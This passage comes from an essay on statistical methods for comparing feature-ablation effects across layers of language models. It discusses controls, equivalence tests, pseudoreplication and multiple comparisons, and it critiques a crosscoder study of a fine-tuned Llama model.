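| 17 | 3 | +1.0 to +2.5 | 100% |

All three features at layer 17 moved every cell towards maturity, while most features at earlier layers moved cells away from it. Early features also control the model's representation of cell state, since the largest shift away from maturity came from a feature at layer 0 and the largest shift towards it came from one at layer 5. With only three features at layer 17 and two at layer 5, there is also too little data to draw firm conclusions about how the layers differ.

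One layer 0 feature moved 54% of cells towards maturity and the rest away from it, so the average shift was close to zero. In the France example, the average drop of 0.2 at layer 16 might likewise combine a real effect on some prompts with the opposite effect on the four prompts where the logit difference rose.

In a separate experiment, Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features at layer 5 one at a time and counted the large, consistent effects on features in later layers. The count fell from about 695,000 at layer 6 to 443,000 at layer 11 and 256,000 at layer 17. Effects tend to fade with distance, but the counts are not enough to tell whether later layers corrected the changes or diluted them.

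Two features at similar depths can also have different effects because they feed into different computations. *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), from Anthropic's May notes on current work, describes two features for "green" in similar middle layers. Both are active when the model answers a question about the colour of grass, but inhibiting only one of them changes the answer, from "Green" to "Red". That feature connects to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, and inhibiting it changes the answer when the model is asked for the code.

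Goel and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to steer the answer to a given prompt. They scored the position of the correct feature from 0 for first to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5. The score was 0.457 when the model saw only the texts on which each feature was most active. Adding the output words that each feature promotes lowered it to 0.446, while adding the downstream features instead lowered it to 0.381. With all three, it was 0.355. Knowing the downstream features helped, but predictions remained poor, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. A weak effect at layer 16 could likewise mean that the latent there serves a different purpose from the one at layer 22. The two would then be different mechanisms, and depth would not explain the weaker effect.

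### Putting layers on a common scale

Several adjustments make effects at different layers easier to compare. Each deals with a different cause.

| Reason the layers differ | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Ablation removes more of the relevant signal at one layer | Replace the latent with its value on the Italy prompt at both layers |
| The stream is longer at one layer | Match the size of the change relative to the stream |
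| Any disturbance does more damage at one layer | Compare with random changes of the same size at the same layer and position |
| Later components compensate | Report the drop with those components held at their normal values, alongside the full drop |
| The information is at different positions | Divide by the effect of patching the whole stream at that layer and position |
| One dictionary fits worse | Repeat the test with the difference between average France and Italy activations |

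The first adjustment uses the dose scale. If a latent at layer 22 has an activation of 6 on the France prompt and 0 on the Italy prompt, setting it to zero is the same as swapping in the Italy value, a dose of −1. If the layer 16 latent has activations of 6 and 4, setting it to zero removes three times the difference between the prompts, a dose of −5. Both ablations change the activation from 6 to 0, but only the one at layer 22 stays within the range between the latent's France and Italy values.

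Comparing two results with the effects of random changes can reverse their order. Suppose that random vectors of the same size lower the logit difference by an average of 0.02 at layer 16 and 0.5 at layer 22. The France latents then have ten times the random effect at layer 16 but only three times at layer 22. The result at layer 16 is more specific, though the latent at layer 22 still matters more to the answer. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* also uses a stricter control, which keeps the magnitude of the change in every coordinate and randomises only the signs.

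Holding later components fixed also excludes the feature's normal effects through them, so the researcher should hold fixed only the components suspected of compensating for the intervention.

### Predictions to fix beforehand

With this many possible causes, a researcher can explain almost any result. A weak effect at layer 16 could be attributed to repair by later layers or to a feature that is not yet fully formed, and one at layer 22 to a longer residual stream vector or to a feature that has already been used. The researcher can also choose how to adjust the figures for the two layers, and one adjustment may happen to bring them together. The layer 16 result tests the circuit claim only if some outcome there would have led the researcher to give up the claim.

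A weak effect is stronger evidence for a circuit claim that predicted it than for a vague one. Suppose an irrelevant latent has no measurable effect 70% of the time, a weak effect 25% of the time and a strong one 5% of the time. If a vague claim makes all three outcomes equally likely, a weak effect has a likelihood ratio of only 0.33/0.25 = 1.3. If a claim gives a weak effect a probability of 80% in advance, the ratio is 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. But the more specific claim also loses more support if there is no effect. If it gives that outcome a probability of only 10%, the ratio is 0.1/0.7 = 0.14, which counts heavily against it.

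Khan and colleagues set their threshold and their rules for excluding a layer before the analysis, so they could not adjust either to suit the results. But they used the same coefficients at every layer and now recommend calibrating them for each layer. The difference between shallow and deep layers emerged from the results, so it still needs a test on other models with the depth stated in advance.

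For the France example, the researcher could commit to the following before running the test:

- **Where the effect should peak.** If a head in layer 18 moves the information, ablation at the word "France" should have its largest effect before that layer, and ablation at the last position should have its largest effect after it.
- **Where it should vanish.** The latent should have no effect at positions before the word "France", because information moves only forwards through the text. Ahmad and colleagues included a similar control, directions upstream of the core neurons, which cannot respond to a change in them.
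- **How large it should be.** The researcher should choose one adjustment and state the smallest effect at layer 16 that would count as support.
- **What would confirm the excuse.** If the researcher expects repair to hide the effect, they should name the components responsible and predict the drop when those are held at their normal values.

Suppose the researcher predicts that the drop at layer 16 will grow from 0.2 to at least 1 once the named components can no longer respond. If it grows to 1.3, the repair explanation has passed a test that could have refuted it, and the weak result is consistent with the circuit. If it stays at 0.2, the repair explanation has failed, and the weak result counts against including the layer 16 latent in the circuit.

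## How to weigh small samples and unequal results

A difference between layers needs no other explanation if chance could have produced it. Suppose ablating a latent at layer A lowers the logit difference by 0.50 on average, with a standard error of 0.05, and ablating its counterpart at layer B lowers it by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. The standard error is the typical distance between the average over the tested prompts and the average over an unlimited supply of similar ones. It equals the standard deviation of the effect across prompts, divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the standard deviation is 0.7 at both layers, 200 prompts at A and 12 at B would give about these standard errors.

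### Testing the difference

A 95% confidence interval covers about two standard errors on either side of an estimate, so it runs from 0.40 to 0.60 at A and from −0.19 to 0.59 at B. (With only twelve prompts, the interval at B should be slightly wider.) The result at B is therefore compatible with no effect at all and also with the same effect as at A. A researcher who writes that the effect is significant at A but not at B is right about each layer, but has not shown that the layers differ. That takes a test of the difference itself:

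(0.50 − 0.20) / √(0.05² + 0.20²) = 0.30 / 0.206 ≈ 1.5

If the true effects were equal, a difference of 1.5 standard errors or more would turn up about 15% of the time.

Gelman (2005) gives the example of two experiments with estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is not significant, because it is 15 with a standard error of 14.1. He and Hal Stern made the same point in a 2006 article, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. Even very unequal p-values can mislead. If two identical experiments give p = 0.005 and p = 0.2, their estimates differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, by the arithmetic in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019).

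The mistake is common in other sciences. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who needed to compare a treatment's effect in males and females tested the difference only 29% of the time. Mostly they just compared whether the effect was significant in each sex. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect in a trust game but not in a risk game. The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed. Calling a feature "specific to layer 22" because its effect is significant only there would be the same mistake.

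The layers in the France example probably do differ. If the effect there also varies by about 0.7 from prompt to prompt, the gap between 1.5 and 0.2 is more than six standard errors. The layer 16 result, like the one at layer B, is compatible with no effect, but it isn't compatible with an effect as large as the one at layer 22.

The formula assumes that the errors at the two layers are independent. If the researcher runs the same twelve prompts at both layers, it is better to calculate the difference on each prompt and average the differences. If the effects at the two layers have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, for example because some prompts are sensitive to any ablation, the standard error of the difference is 0.13 instead of 0.29. A difference of 0.30 is then 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.0. Correlated errors therefore make it easier to detect a difference between layers, although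 they also make the second layer less useful as confirmation.

### Neither a success nor a failure

How strongly does the result at B count against an effect of 0.50? An estimate of 0.20 is one standard error from zero and 1.5 from 0.50, so the likelihood ratio is

exp(−½ × 1²) / exp(−½ × 1.5²) ≈ 1.9

in favour of no effect. Starting from even odds, that raises the probability of no effect to 65%. The same estimate favours an effect of 0.20 over no effect by 1.6 to 1. A tally that records B as a failed replication would treat a ratio of 1.9 as decisive, and one that records it as a success because the estimate is above zero would be no better. The sensible thing to record is the estimate with its standard error. To make B as precise as A, the researcher needs about sixteen times as many prompts.

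One could also average the two layers. The usual method weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which gives A a weight of 400 and B a weight of 25:

(400 × 0.50 + 25 × 0.20) / 425 ≈ 0.48

The standard error of this average is 1/√425, or 0.049, if the errors at the two layers are uncorrelated. Since A has 94% of the weight, "an effect of 0.48 across two layers" is little more than the result at A, and the description makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

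More basically, such an average makes sense only if both estimates are of the same quantity. That is true of two batches of prompts at the same layer, but usually not of latents at different layers, for the same reasons that ablations at different depths have different effects. If the true effects were 0.50 and 0.10, an average of 0.48 would describe neither layer. The test of the difference doesn't justify pooling either, because with so few prompts at B it would detect a gap between 0.50 and 0.10 only about half the time.

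### Claims of no effect

Researchers sometimes want to conclude that a latent does nothing. A non-significant result doesn't support that conclusion, since a small enough experiment will give one for almost any latent. An equivalence test requires the researcher to choose, in advance, the smallest effect that would matter. The claim of no important effect then holds up only if the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In practice, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely within the chosen margin on both sides of zero. (It is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

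At layer B, the 90% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.53, which extends beyond the margin of ±0.10, so the result fails. It would have failed even with an estimate of zero, because the interval would have run from −0.33 to 0.33. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the researcher needs at least 133 prompts to have any chance of passing, and about 420 for an 80% chance if the true effect is zero. Showing that a latent has no effect takes far more data than detecting a strong one.

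### What the sample is a sample of

The standard error of 0.05 at layer A came from counting 200 prompts as 200 independent observations. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, explains how such a count can go wrong. Suppose an ecologist tests whether maple leaves decompose faster one metre deep in a lake than ten metres deep by placing eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference would show that the two spots differ, but not that the depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert calls this mistake pseudoreplication and found it in 27% of 176 ecological studies, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

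Two hundred variants of "The capital of France is" provide less evidence than 200 independent prompts because similar prompts tend to produce similar effects. Suppose the variants come from five sentence templates, with 40 variants each, and effects within a template have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated measurements, each template then counts as about two independent prompts, and all 200 variants count as about ten. The standard error at layer A would be 0.22, making the strong result about as imprecise as the weak one, and layer A's effect of 0.50 would be only 2.2 standard errors from zero.

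Which things to count depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to sample | What adds little |
|---|---|---|
| This latent affects answers about capital cities | Prompts with different wording | More variants of one sentence |
| Latents at layer 16 have weaker effects than those at layer 22 | Latents, from several dictionaries | More prompts for the same few latents |
| Middle layers do this more than late layers | Several middle and several late layers | More latents at one layer of each kind |
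| Models of this type have the circuit | Separately trained models | More layers of one model |

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud tested predictions about one type of model, small recurrent networks, on 300 newly trained ones. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed the thresholds Bugaud had registered in advance. Researchers studying large language models could not train that many, but they can limit their claim to the model they tested. Testing a claim about layer 16 of one model, for example, requires no other layers or models. Twenty years after his first article, Hurlbert himself pointed out that some experiments without replicated treatments still allow valid tests.

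### The best layer of many

Researchers often measure every layer and then report only the strongest estimate. That estimate tends to be too high, for the same reason that the effects of top-ranked latents tend to shrink on new prompts. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true effect of 0.20, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.20. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will average about 0.61, three times the true effect. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it will average about 0.39. In either case, a precise measurement at any other layer will come out near 0.20, and the researcher may look for a reason why the effect peaks at the reported layer, even though the true effect is the same at every layer.

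*Selective inference in complex research* (Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli, 2009) discusses the same problem in genetics, where researchers search the genome for places linked to type 2 diabetes and then estimate the risk at the places that stood out. One standard correction widens the confidence intervals of the selected results. For one layer chosen from 32, the interval extends about 3.2 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96, so the estimate of 0.61 would have an interval from just below zero to 1.24. A simpler remedy is to choose the layer on half of the prompts and measure the effect on the other half. The prompts should be split by template, because otherwise both halves will share the quirks of the same templates.

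In a circuit study, a researcher can select the latent, the token position and the threshold for an effect, as well as the layers. Gelman (2017) attributes many of psychology's unreplicable findings to similar choices about processing and analysis that made low p-values easy to obtain.

### An effect in at least k of n layers

"The effect replicates across layers" can mean that it exists at two layers, at most layers or at all of them. In 2008, Benjamini and Heller published a way to test such claims. The null hypothesis is that fewer than k of the n layers have an effect. One version sorts the layers' p-values from smallest to largest and computes

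p = (n − k + 1) × (the k-th smallest p-value)

This version is valid no matter how the errors at different layers depend on one another. Suppose the p-values at four layers are 0.0001, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.32.

| Claim | Calculation | p |
|---|---|---|
| At least one layer has an effect | 4 × 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| At least two do | 3 × 0.004 | 0.012 |
| At least three do | 2 × 0.01 | 0.02 |
| All four do | 1 × 0.32 | 0.32 |

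The researcher can claim an effect at three or more of the four layers, but not at every layer. With only layers A and B, the p-value for the claim that both have an effect is B's, 0.32, however strong the evidence at A is.

The number n has to include every layer the researcher looked at. If these four were the best of 32, the claim that at least three layers have an effect would have p = 30 × 0.01 = 0.30. The test also doesn't distinguish between causes of an effect, so persistence or shared wording can produce small p-values at every layer.

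### A fine-tuned model at layers 22 and 16

Most of these problems arise in a study by Arshavir Blackwell and John Holman. Blackwell explains in *Inside a Fine-Tuned Language Model* that they fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on archaic translations of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and modern commentary on them. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. To see what had changed, they trained a crosscoder jointly on activations from the original and fine-tuned models. Some of its features were active almost only in the fine-tuned model, and others were shared.

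The layer 22 analysis grouped the shared features into five clusters by which of 779 text chunks they were active on, then patched whole clusters and measured the effect on the model's output. In *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell reports the same analysis at layer 16 of the 28-layer model and concludes that the pattern replicates. Both layers have a small cluster whose features rise and fall together, several larger and looser clusters with strong effects, and one cluster that is active but has no causal role. At both layers, whole clusters have much larger effects than single features.

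The study has several strengths. Blackwell and Holman tested what features do instead of relying on their labels, and found that an easily interpretable feature for avoiding contractions has almost no effect on the output. They also trained a separate SAE on each model and found that using one model's SAE on the other made reconstruction about five times worse. This held for all 779 chunks and across four random seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.078 across the seeds. They repeated the analysis on a second corpus of 1,200 synthetic advertising texts in twelve styles. In March 2026 they corrected figures affected by an error in their code. They also warn that the sample for the inactive cluster at layer 16 is small, and they report its size, mean and peak, which lets readers judge how much it supports.

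For claims about how LoRA changes models in general, though, the sample is two fine-tuned versions of one base model, not 779 chunks or four seeds.

### Fifteen chunks and a peak of 0.191

The supposedly inert cluster at layer 16 has eight features. Over 15 chunks, its mean effect was −0.003 and its largest was 0.191, compared with a largest effect of 0.082 for the corresponding cluster at layer 22. Blackwell calls the layer 16 cluster borderline on its best chunk and inert on average.

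If none of the 15 effects counts as large, the cluster could still have a large effect on nearly one relevant chunk in five. If it had a large effect on a share q of all relevant chunks, the probability of finding no large effect in 15 chunks would be (1 − q)¹⁵, which stays above 5% until q reaches 18%. Blackwell and Holman would need 59 chunks without a large effect to lower this 18% bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. If the effect of 0.191 counts as large, the bound from the 15 chunks rises to 28%.

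The mean is not much more informative. If the peak of 0.191 belongs to one of the 15 chunks, the other 14 must average −0.017, and the standard error of the mean can't be less than 0.014. A 95% interval for the mean then extends at least from −0.033 to 0.027. In the advertising model, the shared cluster with the strongest effects had a peak of 0.65 but a mean of only 0.006, well inside that interval. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but it suggests that an influential cluster can have a mean close to zero and large effects only on rare chunks. If none of the advertising cluster's effects were negative, fewer than 1% of chunks could have had an effect as large as 0.65, and a random sample of 15 would have missed all of them at least 87% of the time.

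That leaves the peak, which tends to rise with the number of chunks. If effects follow a normal distribution around zero, the largest of 276 is on average about 1.6 times as large as the largest of 15. The strongest individual feature at layer 16, number 9868, is active on 276 chunks and had a peak of 0.207, which Blackwell counts as a real effect. If he and Holman patched the feature on all 276 chunks, the inert cluster's peak of 0.191 was only 0.016 lower, with about a twentieth as many chunks. Tested on 276 chunks, the cluster might have had a peak of around 0.3. For the same reason, one can't compare the peaks of 0.191 and 0.082 without knowing how many chunks the second is based on.

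*The Pattern Holds* treats clusters without function as a general phenomenon because at least one appeared in every analysis. But when an algorithm divides features into five clusters, one always has the weakest effect, and a small cluster is a likely candidate. The best evidence comes from the advertising model, where a cluster of 11 features never had an effect above 0.008. Even there, the cluster's mean effect of −0.007 is slightly further from zero than the most influential shared cluster's mean of 0.006. An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance would be a better basis for calling a cluster inert, and the margin could apply to the share of chunks with a large effect instead of the mean.

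### Two of fifteen against three or four of six

Blackwell also reports that the layers differ in how many features specific to the fine-tuned model had a meaningful effect when patched alone. At layer 22, two of 15 did. At layer 16, four of six did according to *The Pattern Holds*, but three of six according to *Inside a Fine-Tuned Language Model*. The two accounts also differ slightly on how often feature 9868 is active, so they may come from before and after the correction.

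Fisher's exact test suits counts this small. Take the version with three of six. Five of the 21 features then have an effect, and the test gives the probability that at least three of the five would fall among the six at layer 16 if layer made no difference:

[C(6,3) × C(15,2) + C(6,4) × C(15,1) + C(6,5)] / C(21,5) = 2,331 / 20,349 ≈ 0.11

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. (The two-sided test gives the same value here.) With four of six, the result is 0.03. One feature on the edge of a threshold therefore decides whether the difference is significant by the usual standard. The confidence intervals are a better guide to how little the counts establish. For two of 15, the 95% interval runs from 2% to 40%. For three of six it runs from 12% to 88%, and for four of six from 22% to 96%.

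All of this treats the 21 features as a sample. A claim about only these features in this crosscoder needs no test, because the counts are complete. A claim about middle and late layers in general rests on a sample of one layer of each kind. Another crosscoder might also yield different features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things and to be active on much of the text. They present this work as preliminary, but a category of features with that tendency may not have stable boundaries.

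Other research gives some reason to expect a difference. *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new features LoRA creates are concentrated in the MLPs of middle layers. That would fit the stronger individual effects at layer 16, but it fits less well with the number of features specific to the fine-tuned model, which was 6 at layer 16 and 15 at layer 22.

### Eighty-one features against one

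The comparison between clusters and single features looks much more decisive. The largest cluster at layer 16, active on passages about death and impermanence, had a peak effect of 1.449, seven times that of feature 9868. Blackwell concludes that the cluster is the right unit of analysis and describes an amplification at that level.

But this cluster has 81 features. If each contributed 0.018 and the contributions simply added up, the total would be about 1.45 without any amplification. Dividing each cluster's peak by its number of features is crude, since the features may peak on different chunks and their effects may not add up, but it shows how much of the pattern could be due to cluster size.

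| Cluster at layer 16 | Features | Peak effect | Peak per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and impermanence | 81 | 1.449 | 0.018 |
| Practical ethics and exemplars | 59 | 1.301 | 0.022 |
| Cosmology and governance | 52 | 0.563 | 0.011 |
| "Inert" | 8 | 0.191 | 0.024 |

The inert cluster ranks first by this measure, even though its 15 chunks gave it few chances to reach a high peak. Its small effect may therefore have little to do with a lack of function.

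The experiment lacks a control with random sets of features of the same size as the cluster, like the one in Li and Subramani's measure of necessity. There are 130 shared features outside the largest cluster at layer 16. Blackwell and Holman could repeatedly draw random sets of 81 from these, match each set to the cluster for how often and how strongly its features are active, and patch it on the same chunks. If the random sets typically had a peak of 1.4, belonging to the cluster would add nothing. If they typically had a peak of 0.5, the cluster would be a meaningful group. The same control with sets of eight features would show whether the inert cluster has less effect than expected for any eight features.

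The researchers have planned a related experiment, which removes features from a cluster one at a time to find the smallest group that keeps the effect. That would show whether a few features produce most of the effect. The random sets would still be needed, because a random group of 81 features may also include a few with strong effects.

### Whether the clusters are groups, and whether they are circuits

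To judge how well the clusters are separated, Blackwell and Holman used the silhouette score. For each feature, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score is the average over all features. It can range from −1 to 1. At layer 16 it was 0.098 and at layer 22 it was 0.119. With a score of 0.1, a typical feature is only about 10% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. Blackwell acknowledges that the score at layer 16 is low by conventional standards and relies on the fact that the chunks in each cluster have a common theme. He suggests that features in middle layers may be less cleanly separated. Before explaining a difference of 0.021, one would want to know how much the score changes when the clustering runs on a different sample of chunks.

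Blackwell and Holman ran k-means with k = 5 at both layers, so finding five clusters at each is not evidence of replication. Finding one tight cluster and several loose ones at both layers is more informative, because the procedure doesn't always produce that pattern. For example, among the 81 features specific to the advertising model, three of the five clusters were tight, and the silhouette was 0.439. Running the same procedure on shuffled activations would show how often only one of the five clusters is tight by chance.

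A higher silhouette score would not confirm what the clusters do, either. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared groups of features formed by concept with groups formed by geometric clustering, on five prompts. The geometric groups were more compact, but their members' activation patterns were less similar (0.130, against 0.762 for the groups formed by concept). So the low scores don't refute Blackwell and Holman's clusters.

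The tight clusters are called circuits. At layer 16, the tight cluster has 11 features, and three principal components (the directions along which activity varies most) account for 95% of the variance in their activity. The first alone accounts for 86%, so the features are largely redundant. They could all respond to the same cue in the text, or the dictionary could have split one feature into 11. In the advertising model, the cluster whose effect never rose above 0.008 was among the tightest, so tightness does not indicate causal importance.

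A circuit also needs connections. Features that are active together at one layer don't feed into one another, because they are parallel descriptions of the same activations, so any connections would have to run to earlier or later layers. Blackwell and Holman analysed layers 16 and 22 separately and found different themes. Those at layer 16 are more concrete, such as death and the lives of exemplary people, while those at layer 22 are more abstract, such as reasoning and obligation. The form of organisation therefore replicates across the two layers, but no individual features were matched between them.

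They could test for a connection by removing the cluster for death and impermanence at layer 16, on passages not used for the clustering, and measuring how much each cluster at layer 22 changes. They would again compare the result with the effect of removing random sets of 81 equally active features. If one of the abstract clusters lost much more of its activity when they removed the death and impermanence cluster than when they removed the random sets, they would have evidence that the two clusters are connected. They could then test whether the layers in between compute anything or only carry the signal.
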